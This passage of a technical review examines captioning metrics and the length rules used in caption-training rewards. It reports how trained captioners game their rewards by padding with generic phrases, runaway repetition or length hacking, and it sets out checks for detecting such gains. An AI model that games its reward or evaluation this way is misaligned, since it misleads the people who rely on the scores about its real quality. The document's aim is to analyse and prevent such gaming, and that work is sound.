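*Can Audio Captions Be Evaluated with Image Caption Metrics?* (2021) proposed FENSE, which combines a measure of meaning with a check for errors. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns the candidate and references into lists of numbers, and the program measures their similarity. A second program looks for faults such as repeated or missing words. *AVI-Bench* (2026), which uses FENSE to score descriptions of video with sound, gives this formula:

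FENSE = (1 − 0.9 × p) × s

Here p is the estimated probability that the caption contains a fluency error, and s is its similarity to the closest reference. A caption that certainly contains an error loses 90% of its score. Because s uses the closest reference, a caption can score well by matching one person's description, whereas CIDEr averages over all the references.

The 2021 paper used two datasets, AudioCaps and Clotho, to test how often each metric agreed with people about which of two captions was better. Each cell in the table gives the AudioCaps figure first, then the Clotho figure. BLEURT is a metric trained on human ratings of text.

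| Metric | Two human captions | Two machine captions | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 66.0%, 54.8% | 60.1%, 57.8% | 71.7%, 65.4% |
| CIDEr | 56.2%, 51.4% | 61.2%, 56.0% | 71.0%, 63.2% |
| SPICE | 50.2%, 44.3% | 49.1%, 48.9% | 59.7%, 56.3% |
| BLEURT | 77.3%, 59.0% | 72.4%, 67.4% | 79.3%, 71.6% |
| FENSE | 64.5%, 60.5% | 84.6%, 72.8% | 85.3%, 75.7% |

FENSE had the best overall agreement, and its lead was largest when both captions were machine-generated. SPICE, which makes up half of SPIDEr, did no better than guessing on those pairs. When both captions were human-written, and fluency errors should be rare, FENSE was less impressive and fell well behind BLEURT on AudioCaps. Much of FENSE's advantage may come from catching broken sentences, so that advantage could shrink as captioners become more fluent.

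Among 723 machine-generated captions, 96.8% of those the error detector flagged did contain an error, but it missed almost a quarter of the faulty ones.

### From SPIDEr to FENSE at DCASE

DCASE, a yearly sound-analysis competition, used SPIDEr to rank captioning systems. In 2023 it switched to SPIDEr-FL, which adds a penalty from a fluency detector trained on audio captions. DCASE's *Automated Audio Captioning* (2023) describes the penalty but gives no reason for it. The likely reason is that earlier work neglected grammar. The organisers' baseline system scored 0.270 on SPIDEr and 0.261 on SPIDEr-FL.

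Figures from Wizwand's *Automated Audio Captioning on Clotho DCASE 2023 Task 6A (eval)*, a leaderboard of published results, show that the penalty can change a ranking. The table lists its five systems in order of SPIDEr, with all scores multiplied by 100.

| SPIDEr | SPIDEr-FL | Sentence-BERT similarity | FENSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.4 | 31.5 | 53.0 | 48.8 |
| 33.0 | 33.0 | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| 32.7 | 32.7 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
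| 31.4 | 31.4 | 52.3 | 52.2 |
| 26.9 | 26.7 | 49.5 | 49.2 |

The system with the highest SPIDEr score is third on SPIDEr-FL and last on FENSE. If each flagged caption loses 90% of its score, the drops in both metrics imply that the detector flagged about 9% of this system's captions. It flagged almost none from the next two systems. The leaderboard doesn't include how each system was trained, so the errors can't be traced to a particular reward.

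In 2024 the competition ranked systems by FENSE. DCASE's *Automated Audio Captioning* (2024) still lists SPIDEr and SPIDEr-FL among the metrics to report, but they no longer affected the ranking. It gives no reason for this change either, though FENSE's closer agreement with human judgments would be a good one.

That was the competition's last captioning task to date. Mesaros and Serizel's *Challenge tasks for DCASE2025* and *Challenge tasks for DCASE2026* list tasks on answering questions about recordings and searching audio instead. FENSE is still used elsewhere, as *AVI-Bench* shows.

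### Would a fluency check work as a reward?

DCASE used these checks to rank finished systems. A check used in a training reward has to be harder to exploit, because training can push the captioner toward errors that the check doesn't detect.

A rough calculation suggests that the detector doesn't need to be very accurate. Suppose a fragment such as "with a" raises a caption's score by 47%, as in the earlier four-image example, and a detected error reduces the score by 90%. Adding the fragment then lowers the expected score if the detector catches it more than 36% of the time. For a gain of 5.5%, which is closer to the average effect on COCO, the detector needs to catch it only 6% of the time.

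The detector's overall success rate of 76% is far above both thresholds, but an average can hide a kind of error that the detector almost never catches. Training with the detector as a reward would make those errors more common, because only they would still raise the score. Its accuracy on ordinary captions therefore can't establish that it would work as a reward. Cho and colleagues did use their grammar term as a reward, and it suppressed the repetition, although they had trained it on artificial errors of much the same type.

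A fluency check also doesn't remove the incentive for predictable wording, because generic sentences are usually fluent. The 2024 DCASE baseline avoids repeating content words when it generates captions, and the fluency penalty lowered its SPIDEr score by only 0.5%. Yet its captions for 1,045 recordings used only 551 different words, while the dataset's human captions contain about 4,500. The baseline was trained only with cross-entropy, so a reward can't have caused the small vocabulary, but neither SPIDEr-FL's fluency penalty nor FENSE's would have discouraged it.

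## How is length gamed and controlled in long captions today?

Multimodal models, which are language models that also take in images, video or sound, now routinely write captions of a hundred words or more. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, compared several of them on the same images. Captions averaged 131 words for the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 220 for GPT-5.4 and 362 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. (The paper doesn't state the unit, which is probably words.)

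CIDEr-D can't grade long captions against COCO's ten-word references, because its length factor reduces their scores to almost zero. Long references don't solve the problem. *AVSCap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored video captions against detailed human descriptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 0.0032 on CIDEr and the much weaker Qwen2.5-Omni-3B got 0.0007, on a scale where good COCO captioners score above 1. The paper attributes the low scores to n-gram matching in general, but the length factor probably contributed if the scores came from the standard code.

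### Scores for long captions

Researchers now use language models to judge long captions, in three main ways.

- **Checked claims.** A model splits the caption into short factual claims, such as "the door is red", and checks each one. Precision is the share of the caption's claims that are true, and recall is the share of a reference's claims that the caption covers. The benchmark DCScore measures correctness and completeness in this way.
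- **Questions answered from the caption.** A model that can't see the image answers questions about it using only the caption. CaptionQA is a benchmark of this type.
- **Pairwise preference.** A judge sees two captions of the same image and picks the better one. CapArena turns many such choices into a score for each captioner, which can be negative.

Scoring by claim recall or question answering favours long captions. An extra true fact may answer another question, and an extra false one lowers the score only if a question covers it. Precision favours short captions, as it does in BLEU.

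### CapRL: better answers, worse captions

CapRL-3B, a captioner from 2025, was trained with a reward equal to the share of questions that a text-only model answered correctly from its caption. Ye and colleagues tested the released model, their baseline for it (Qwen2.5-VL-3B), and their own captioner, BalCapRL-3B.

| Captioner | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
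| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| CapRL-3B | 48.6 | 82.6 | −50.6 | 403 |
| BalCapRL-3B | 50.8 | 75.0 | −3.8 | 175 |

CapRL's captions were three times as long as the baseline's and far better for answering questions, but the judge rated them lower. DCScore also rose, so a researcher who used only claim-based and question-based metrics would have seen a clear improvement.

Length alone doesn't explain CapRL's low preference score, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's captions were almost as long and scored 79.8 on CapArena. CapRL's sample captions suggest that the content of the extra text was the problem. Its caption for a photograph of a carved pumpkin had ten numbered headings and mentioned hair made of paper or cardboard and a label with the number 4. Neither detail appears in a person's detailed description of the same photograph.

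Ye and colleagues blame the reward, which ignores fluency. CapRL also differed from their captioner in its training data and method, so this comparison can't prove that the reward was the cause. They have better evidence from removing parts of their own reward.

### BalCapRL's three rewards

BalCapRL combines three rewards, each between 0 and 1. Precision is the share of the caption's claims that are true and describe something a person could point to in the image, such as "a red door", which rules out phrases like "adds depth". Recall is the share of claims in a reference caption that the new caption covers. The language reward averages a judge's ratings for clarity, fluency and coherence. GPT-5-mini wrote the references, and the smaller model GPT-4o-mini did the judging during training.

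For each image, the captioner writes eight captions. The training program takes each caption's precision, subtracts the average for the eight, and divides by their standard deviation. It does the same for recall and language, then makes captions with a high weighted sum of the three results more probable. GRPO, the usual method, adds the rewards before comparing captions, so a precise but clumsy caption can get the same score as a fluent but inaccurate one.

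The next table shows the results of removing one part at a time from a version that weighted the three rewards equally.

| Version | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Complete | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| No language reward | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
| No recall reward | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
| No precision reward | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
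| No pointing test | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |
| Rewards added first | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |

Without the language reward, the captioner behaved much like CapRL. Its captions nearly tripled in length, its claim and question scores were the best in the table, and its preference score fell to −51.0. It had the same training images and starting model as the complete version, so the language reward must be responsible for the difference.

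Without the pointing test, the captioner padded its captions in another way. For a photograph of three stone blocks, it wrote at length about balance, harmony and "the enduring beauty of nature". Such remarks count as correct claims because a judge can hardly mark them as false. They serve the same purpose as the common phrases that CIDEr-trained captioners use.

With the final weights, BalCapRL improved all three scores on each of the three models it trained, but it also made their captions 34% to 68% longer. Some of the gain in DCScore and CaptionQA may therefore come from length, although the rise in preference suggests that the added text was mostly worth reading. The text wasn't always accurate, as in a caption for a photograph of a statue that mentions a gloved hand where the human description has a hand made of stone.

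The team also combined precision, recall and language into b-CapScore using the harmonic mean, which stays low if any of them is low. Its model rankings correlated with people's preferences at 0.956, compared with 0.943 for DCScore. But CapRL-3B still scored slightly above the baseline (47.4 against 46.2), so the score didn't reflect the drop in preference.

### Captions that shrink without a length rule

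BalCapRL controls length through the language reward. A caption keeps this reward only if

0.5 ≤ (caption length ÷ reference length) ≤ 2

with both lengths in tokens. Outside that range the language reward is zero, while the rewards for precision and recall stay the same. The team tested this rule against no rule, a gradual penalty and other limits.

| Length rule | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
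|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 | 81 |
| Linear penalty | 52.7 | 72.7 | −33.0 | 90 |
| Ratio from 0.5 to 2 | 52.0 | 75.3 | −19.0 | 203 |
| Ratio up to 3, no minimum | 39.4 | 71.4 | −31.0 | 80 |
| Ratio from 0.5 to 1 | 46.1 | 74.0 | −17.7 | 121 |
| Ratio from 0.5 to 3 | 54.0 | 75.9 | −62.7 | 313 |
| Ratio from 0.5 to 6 | 54.5 | 75.8 | −36.7 | 280 |

Without a length rule, training shortened captions from 131 words to 81. Ye and colleagues suggest that the captioner was avoiding mistakes by writing less. An upper limit alone made no difference, so it was the minimum length that kept captions from shrinking.

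Their other results point to the language reward instead. The version without it had no working length rule either, because the rule acts only on that reward. This version kept the reward for precision, yet its captions grew to 375 words, so the language reward is the main difference between 375 words and 81. The judge is instructed to mark down overloaded sentences, unnecessary detail and repetition, and a short caption is the easiest way to avoid all three. Avoiding mistakes may still have played a part, but it didn't make captions shorter on its own.

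Raising the upper limit from 2 to 3 lengthened the captions by half, lowered the preference score by more than 40 points, and raised the other two scores slightly. Beyond that, the results are irregular. The two tables appear to include the same captioner, but it scores −12.0 on CapArena in the earlier table and −19.0 in this one, so differences of a few points mean little.

### Was the all-or-nothing rule better?

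The linear penalty is zero inside an accepted range of ratios and grows steadily outside it:

penalty = λ × distance of the ratio from the accepted range

where λ sets its strength. Ye and colleagues argue that linear penalties push captions towards the reference length too early in training, before the captioner has tried other lengths. That argument fits a penalty on every departure from the reference length. It fits the tested version less well, since this one leaves a free range.

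The all-or-nothing rule produced longer captions and a better preference score than the linear penalty, with almost the same DCScore. This may be because the two rules treat a caption just below the minimum length differently. The linear penalty barely reduces its reward, so a captioner trained with a language judge that rewards short captions can settle there. The all-or-nothing rule removes the caption's entire language reward, so it is safer to stay well inside the range.

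But the comparison changed both the form of the penalty and what it applied to. The linear penalty was subtracted from the combined result for all three rewards, while the all-or-nothing rule affected only the language reward. A linear penalty on the language reward alone would have been a fairer test.

The linear penalty also raised DCScore from 39.0 to 52.7, which average length can't explain, since captions were only nine words longer on average than with no rule. But those lengths come from the CapArena images, and captions for the DCScore images may have differed more in length. The average could also hide a mixture of very short and very long captions.

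### A learned reward that favoured long audio captions

A reward learned from human choices can also favour longer captions. In *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences*, Hegde, Mahfuz and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict which of two captions of a recording people would prefer. Its input came from CLAP, which matches sounds with text much as CLIP matches images with text. They used the predicted preference, a number between 0 and 1, as the reward in self-critical training.

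In their first experiments, they report, "length based reward hacking was dominant". They don't say how long the captions became. They added a penalty for captions longer than an expected length of 13:

new reward = old reward − α × (1 − 13/c) × max(0, c − 13)

For captions longer than 13, the penalty is α × (c − 13)² ÷ c, where c is the caption's length and α sets the penalty's strength. The penalty starts small and grows with length. The value of α was 0.4 for the public dataset AudioCaps and 1.0 for the company's own recordings.

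| Caption length | Penalty, α = 0.4 | Penalty, α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 2.45 |
| 26 | 2.60 | 6.50 |

The old reward can't exceed 1, so the penalty cancels almost all the reward a caption of length 20 could earn on AudioCaps, and on the company's recordings it pushes the total well below zero. Short captions aren't penalized, so the method relies on the learned reward to discourage captions that leave too much out.

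Listeners compared captions from before and after training with the penalty. The next table gives the share of comparisons that the trained captioner won, excluding ties.

| Recordings | Ordinary | Difficult |
|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps | 48.0% | 53.9% |
| Company's own | 53.4% | 59.1% |

The trained captioner did slightly worse than the original on ordinary AudioCaps recordings and beat it most clearly on the company's difficult recordings. Annotators had rejected both earlier captions for each of those, so the original captioner's baseline was low. For AudioCaps, the team defined the difficult recordings as the 250 with the lowest FENSE scores, which may also have favoured whichever captioner wrote something different.

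Training with the penalty produced usable captions. Hegde and colleagues don't report the same comparison for captions from a model trained without it, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

### Runaway repetition in video captions

Captions of videos with sound can run to more than a thousand tokens, and captioners sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase until they reach the limit. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *AVoCaDO*, aimed their length rule at this problem. It gives a caption a separate length reward:

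- 1 for fewer than 2,048 tokens
- a steadily falling amount from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens
- 0 for 4,096 tokens or more

The team based these limits partly on captions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for videos of up to 100 seconds. The captions averaged fewer than 1,437 tokens and rarely exceeded 3,982. The upper limit also kept the video and its caption within the model's context window.

AVoCaDO combines the length reward with two others, one for covering points on a checklist and one for reporting dialogue correctly. The team trained the captioner with and without the length reward, keeping the other two in both cases.

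| Test set | Measure | Without length reward | With length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| video-SALMONN-2 | Captions with runaway repetition | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| video-SALMONN-2 | Missing or invented events | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Daily-Omni | Captions with runaway repetition | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Daily-Omni | Questions answered from the caption | 49.5% | 50.1% |

The number of repetitive captions fell from about 19 to 2 on the first test set (483 videos) and from about 34 to 7 on the second (684 videos). The other two figures barely changed, so the rule reduced repetition without making captions noticeably more or less informative.

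The rule works even though it doesn't check for repetition. The training program compares eight captions of the same video, and if all eight have fewer than 2,048 tokens, they receive the same length reward, which cancels out. The rule therefore affects training only when at least one caption reaches 2,048 tokens, which a caption stuck in a loop is likely to do.

AVSCap, a later captioner built on the same base model, uses a fixed minimum caption length as well as a maximum. A caption gets 1 point if its length is between 200 and 2,048, and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues included the minimum because shorter captions usually leave out sounds or visual details, and the maximum to prevent repetition.

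The length maximum matters more here than the paper's description of it as a coarse check suggests. AVSCap's other two rewards measure how much of the reference's speech the caption reproduces and how many of the reference's linked sights and sounds it covers. Both measure recall, so neither falls when a caption adds something false or irrelevant. The reward therefore doesn't penalize extra text in captions up to the maximum of 2,048.

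The team's benchmark has the same gap. It splits human descriptions into events and scores a caption by the share of those events it covers. AVSCap scored 60.4 and AVoCaDO 49.3. Some of that lead could come from saying more, and the score wouldn't show whether any of the added content was wrong.

### Counting claims instead of words

A busy street takes more words to describe than an empty wall, so *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of claims in a caption with the number in a reference. Its reward, CuRe, deducts nothing until the caption has 1.5 times as many claims as the reference. The deduction then grows steadily to a maximum of 0.2 at 2.5 times as many. If the reference has 20 claims, a caption with 30 loses nothing, one with 40 loses 0.1, and one with 50 or more loses 0.2.

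A second safeguard limits the credit for true details that the reference doesn't mention. Each counts half as much as a detail that matches the reference, and recall counts them only up to the number of reference claims that the caption missed.

Suppose the reference has 20 claims and a caption matches 10 of them, for a recall of 0.50. Ten further true details raise recall to 0.60, and a cap prevents any more from raising it further. Without the cap, 30 further details would raise recall to 0.71 and 100 would raise it to 0.86, even though the caption still missed half of the reference. Gao and colleagues report that without the cap a captioner may raise its recall by adding correct but redundant details, but they give no figures.

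In this example, the precision part of the reward discourages padding before the length penalty begins. The first ten claims all match the reference and earn full credit, so precision is 1. Adding ten unmatched details at half credit lowers it to 0.75. CuRe gives precision a weight of 0.7 and recall 0.3, so the total falls from 0.85 to 0.71.

The results fit this incentive. On DREAM-1K, a benchmark that checks the events in video descriptions, training with CuRe raised precision from 31.4% to 48.2% and lowered recall from 38.8% to 36.3%, so the captions were more accurate but covered slightly fewer events. No experiment removed only the length penalty, so it may have contributed little to these results.

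### Where long captions go wrong

Penalties on total length treat all parts of a caption alike. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined each quarter of a caption separately. They split detailed human descriptions of 198 images into claims and checked captions from six models against them. They labeled a caption sentence supported if it matched a claim, contradicted if it conflicted with one, and generic if it did neither.

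| Share of sentences, weighted by type of claim | First quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 52.7% | 33.3% |
| Generic | 10.3% | 28.1% |

Contradictions were most common in the middle of captions, where their share was about 10 percentage points higher than in the first quarter. Captions usually open with the main objects and then move on to small details, which are easier to get wrong. Near the end, models often wrote remarks like "the overall atmosphere is calm and pleasant". For three of the six models, the last quarter had fewer contradictions than the first.

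The generic category includes correct details that the human description left out. Late sentences tend to cover minor things, so some of the increase may be accurate description. The team also ran the check on the human descriptions and found 94.5% support in their last quarter, but it was comparing each description with claims taken from that same description.

Their training method, PAGER, rewards supported details in the middle of a caption and penalises vague sentences in the last quarter. It also sets a length budget for each image, in characters, which rises with the number of claims in the reference:

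- budget = L₀ + k × number of reference claims
- penalty = λ × ln(1 + characters over budget)

Here L₀, k and λ are constants. Hu and colleagues include the budget because a captioner can cover more claims by writing more. They report that PAGER made captions better grounded across positions and more often preferred in pairwise comparisons.

Because this penalty is logarithmic, the first 10 characters over budget add 2.4λ, and the next 90 together add only 2.2λ. Cutting a sentence therefore reduces the penalty substantially when a caption is slightly over budget, but only a little when it is far over. The audio penalty has the opposite shape near its limit, where the first extra word adds very little.

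### Comparing the rules

| System | Unit of length | Limit | Penalises | How it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BalCapRL | Tokens | Relative: 0.5 to 2 times the reference | Short and long | All-or-nothing |
| Hegde and colleagues | Not stated | Fixed: 13 | Long | Gradual, no maximum |
| AVoCaDO | Tokens | Fixed: 2,048 to 4,096 | Long | Gradual, up to a maximum |
| AVSCap | Probably tokens | Fixed: 200 to 2,048 | Short and long | All-or-nothing |
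| CuRe | Claims | Relative: 1.5 to 2.5 times the reference | Long | Gradual, up to a maximum |
| PAGER | Characters | Relative: budget based on reference claims | Long | Gradual, flattening out |

BalCapRL and AVoCaDO provide the best evidence because each trained the same captioner with and without its length rule. Without the rule, BalCapRL's captioner wrote too little, while AVoCaDO's sometimes wrote endlessly. A rule that worked for one reward may therefore be useless for another. BalCapRL's upper limit, for example, didn't help without a minimum. The papers on audio, AVSCap and CuRe don't isolate the effect of their rules.

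Most of these rules discourage captions that are too long, whereas BLEU's brevity penalty discourages ones that are too short. Checklists, recall and question answering reward a captioner for writing more, so people who use them mainly penalise long output. Some of BalCapRL's rewards favour longer captions and others favour shorter ones, so it needs both an upper and a lower limit on length.

The table compares the incentives for a 100-word reference, assuming that claims and tokens increase in proportion to words. The first three numeric columns show the share of the score or reward that a caption keeps, and the last shows what CuRe deducts.

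| Words in the caption | BLEU's brevity penalty | CIDEr-D's length factor | BalCapRL, language reward | CuRe's deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.223 | about 10⁻²² | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.513 | about 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.779 | 0.004 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 120 | 1 | 0.004 | 1 | 0 |
| 200 | 1 | about 10⁻⁶⁰ | 1 | 0.1 |
| 250 | 1 | about 10⁻¹³⁶ | 0 | 0.2 |

CIDEr-D's length factor rewards a captioner for adding or removing words until its caption matches the reference length exactly. In BalCapRL and CuRe, length makes no difference within a wide range, so a captioner gains nothing by adding a phrase like "with a" just to reach a target.

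An all-or-nothing length rule still rewards padding when a caption falls just short of the limit. Under AVSCap's rule, a 190-token caption gains one of three possible points by adding any ten tokens. BalCapRL has a similar threshold at half the reference length, but a caption that crosses it regains a language reward, which the judge should reduce for obvious filler. AVSCap has no language reward, so it lacks this check. Neither paper reports whether captions cluster just inside the limits.

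The rules also differ in how they penalize captions that are far too long. CIDEr-D multiplies the whole score by its length factor, so nothing else in the caption can make up for the wrong length. AVoCaDO's rule can remove only one of three possible points, and an 8,000-token caption loses no more than a 4,096-token caption. If all eight captions of a video are that long, they all get a length reward of zero, so the rule does not favor the shortest.

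## How can a real improvement be told from a gamed one?

The clearest warning sign is that human captions score below machine captions that people consider worse. This happened in COCO's 2015 captioning competition, before self-critical training existed.

### Human captions below machine captions

*Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016) reports that the competition's top five systems scored between 0.886 and 0.943 on CIDEr-D with five references, while the human captions scored 0.854 and came eighth. People also judged the 15 most promising entries and the human captions. The first two measures in the table decided the winners.

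| Captions | At least as good as a human caption | Passed as human | Correctness, out of 5 | Detail, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 63.8% | 67.5% | 4.84 | 3.43 |
| Five best systems | 24.6–27.3% | 26.8–32.2% | 3.92–4.15 | 2.57–2.83 |

*SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) correlated the metrics' scores with the first of these measures. Across the 15 entries and the human captions, the correlation was 0.05 for BLEU-4, 0.43 for CIDEr, 0.53 for METEOR and 0.88 for SPICE, the metric it introduced. Only SPICE ranked the human captions first. These correlations depend heavily on where a metric ranks the human captions, because people rated them so far above the entries.

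A model that scores above humans hasn't necessarily gamed the metric, because a caption close to the average of everyone's wording can outscore individual people, as calculated earlier. But once a model scores that high, a further gain on the metric is poor evidence of a better caption.

The mismatch remained with stronger captioners. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, took 500 COCO test images, each with one human caption and captions from four machines. Four of the researchers rated the captions in shuffled order without knowing their sources. They scored precision (how accurate the caption is) and recall (how much of the important content it covers) from 1 to 5. The total is the average of the two, minus penalties for problems such as bad grammar or wordiness.

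| Captions | Precision | Recall | Total | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.82 | 4.35 | 4.56 | 111.5 | 23.7 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 4.25 | 141.8 | 26.4 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 138.4 | 25.6 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 4.06 | 128.5 | 24.3 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 110.7 | 21.0 |

CIDEr ranks the four models in the right order but scores VinVL-large 30 points above the human captions. It gives Up-Down and the human captions almost the same score, although the raters put those two furthest apart. SPICE ranked the human captions first in the earlier test but also fails to do so here, though it had only four references per image instead of 40.

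For a photograph of a broken hydrant, the machine-generated caption "A red fire hydrant spewing water on a street" scored 139.2 on CIDEr. Another machine's caption used "spraying" instead of "spewing" and scored 205.2. Both left out the rainbow in the spray. The human caption mentioned it and raters gave that caption full marks, but it scored only 120.5 on CIDEr.

Agreement between raters was high (a kappa of 0.86 for precision and 0.82 for recall, where 1 is perfect). But the second rater checked and corrected the first rater's scores instead of scoring from scratch, so these figures overstate the agreement to expect between independent raters. Shuffling also can't hide a recognisably human style.

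### Deliberately bad captions

Researchers can also test a metric with deliberately bad captions. Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, replaced words in human COCO captions and scored the altered captions against the other four captions of each image. The metrics they tested included BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by meaning in context.

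| Change to the human captions | BLEU | METEOR | CIDEr-D | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.95 | 24.41 | 0.896 | 0.551 |
| "People" becomes a placeholder | 19.53 | 24.24 | 0.878 | 0.547 |
| "Woman" becomes "man" | 19.63 | 24.15 | 0.889 | 0.549 |
| "A" becomes a placeholder | 9.20 | 20.03 | 0.490 | 0.480 |
| As many random content words become placeholders | 13.63 | 19.58 | 0.500 | 0.413 |

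Replacing every "woman" with "man" in the captions lowers CIDEr-D by less than one point on its usual scale, partly because "woman" makes up only 0.5% of the words. A systematic error of this kind can therefore go unnoticed in an average score.

Losing "a" lowers BLEU more than losing the same number of content words. The two losses lower CIDEr-D by about the same amount, probably because a placeholder for "a" also breaks longer n-grams such as "riding a horse".

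In a harsher test, the team searched the training captions for the sentence that would score highest on BLEU if used for every item. On MSVD, a set of short videos with up to 41 references each, "A man is playing" scored 30.6 on BLEU-4, while the best system at the time scored 47.9. On the Chinese captions of another video dataset, VATEX, one sentence about a man in black dancing in a room scored about as high as people did.

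| Captions | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr-D | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 17.3 | 22.1 | 45.8 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| The same sentence for every video | 19.2 | 22.5 | 45.8 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

The repeated sentence was probably scored against ten references and each human caption against nine, which could explain its small lead. The result is still bad for every metric here except CIDEr-D. Even BERTScore, which doesn't count n-grams, scored the useless sentence within 0.03 of the human captions.

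CIDEr-D had an easier test than BLEU because the team didn't search for the sentence that would score highest on CIDEr-D. Its good result also covers only one kind of bad caption, a single sentence used for the whole dataset. The test doesn't cover fragments such as "with a", which raise the score of a caption that already fits its image.

### How well do current metrics agree with people?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, compared 33 metrics on six collections of human ratings. They used Kendall's τ, which takes pairs of captions that people rated differently and compares how many the metric ranks correctly with how many it ranks incorrectly. Scores are multiplied by 100, and 0 is no better than chance.

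On Flickr8k-Expert, one of the older collections, CIDEr scored 43.9 and BLEU-4 scored 30.8. The best metric, Rigel, a multimodal model fine-tuned on human ratings, scored 59.9. On the three recent collections, the best metrics were multimodal models that rate a caption from 0 to 9 without training on human scores.

Even the best scores are less impressive than they look, because they combine two abilities. One is spotting captions with the lowest possible rating, most of which obviously don't belong to the image. The other is ranking the rest. For the recent collection Polaris, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives:

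τ = 0.45 × (2 × AUC − 1) + 0.55 × τ for the remaining captions

AUC is the probability that the metric scores a randomly chosen lowest-rated caption below a randomly chosen better one. The best metric had an AUC of 0.967, so detecting the worst captions contributed 42 of its 60.5 points. Nearly all modern metrics do this well. But two competing captioners usually both write acceptable captions, so comparing them depends mainly on the second ability, ranking acceptable captions. The best metrics scored about 33 on that.

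That is close to how well people do. The average of the other raters' scores, used in place of the metric, scored 31.1 on the same captions. Three of the multimodal judges did significantly better, which is possible because one person's rating is noisy. Most other metrics did significantly worse.

Choosing the better of two captions for the same image is even closer to the task of comparing captioners. But Polaris has only 539 suitable pairs and Spica, another recent collection, has 308, too few to distinguish any of the eight best metrics from one another.

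Metrics trained on human ratings can also have inflated scores. Spica's training data contain 68.4% of the ratings in the Polaris test set. Pearl, a metric trained on Spica, scored 61.3 on Polaris, which would have put it first. After Zhang and colleagues retrained it without the duplicates, it scored 57.6 and ranked twelfth.

There is less evidence for detailed captions. *GroundCap* (2025), which tested captions that link phrases to parts of an image, found no correlation stronger than 0.2 between human ratings and BLEU-4, METEOR or ROUGE-L. *CapArena* (2025) warns that a metric can match human preferences on most pairs of captions and still overrate certain captioners. Testing on more images doesn't remove this error, because the metric overrates the same captioners each time.

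How caption length affects a score depends on whether the metric uses references. *Evaluating Remote Sensing Image Captions Beyond Metric Biases* (2026) had a language model write the same facts about aerial images at three lengths. Reference-based scores fell sharply as captions got longer, while reference-free scores stayed stable. Among short captions, however, reference-based scores can rise with length. *AGIC* (2025) found slightly higher CIDEr, METEOR and SPICE scores for longer captions, but no consistent gain beyond 15 words.

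*CapRiCorn-1K* (2026), a benchmark for video captions, reports that average caption length correlates with its scores for accuracy (0.53), coverage (0.56) and consistent references to the same subject (0.43). Correlations this large make it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that its scores are "not directly associated" with length. They don't prove that the scores reward length itself, though, since better models may simply write longer captions. Scoring captions that state the same facts at several lengths, as in the aerial test, would separate the two explanations.

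None of these comparisons shows how reliable a metric would be as a training target. Caglayan and colleagues argue more generally that a high correlation with human judgments isn't enough to call a metric reliable, and that the metric also needs to be tested with adversarial captions.

### Six checks on a claimed gain

Suppose a paper reports a CIDEr-D score of 130.0 for a new captioner and 128.0 for an older one. Anyone with both sets of captions can run the following checks.

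| Check | Result that suggests gaming | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Score both with the same metric, references and n-gram frequencies | The gain depends on one choice, such as leaving out the end token | Tricks that work under any settings |
| Delete broken endings and rescore | The gain shrinks or disappears | Padding elsewhere, and finished but generic captions |
| Compare the distributions of caption length | Captions bunch at a length that the score favours | Filler that replaces useful words |
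| Count repeated words and distinct captions | Repetition rises or the same captions recur more often | Varied captions with false details |
| Use a metric that wasn't the training target | Only the target improves | Weaknesses that both metrics share |
| Have people compare the captions blind | People see no improvement | Small differences, and errors that raters overlook |

The first check is whether the scores being compared were computed the same way, and it often exposes a mismatch in scoring rather than gaming. Human COCO captions scored 111.5 on CIDEr in Kasai and colleagues' study and about 88 in Caglayan and colleagues'. Both studies used four references per image, but the first used 500 images and the second 5,000. If both took n-gram frequencies from the references being scored, human captions would lose fewer points on the smaller set for phrases that no reference contains. Neither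 paper tests this explanation, but the 23-point difference is far larger than the gain in question.

A paper should therefore state the version of CIDEr, the number of references, the source of the frequencies and whether the reward counted the end token, as the signature described earlier does. Papers that use multimodal judges should be just as specific. When Zhang and colleagues changed only how they read one judge's rating from its output, the judge's agreement with people on Flickr8k-Expert changed by 2.4 to 3.0 points.

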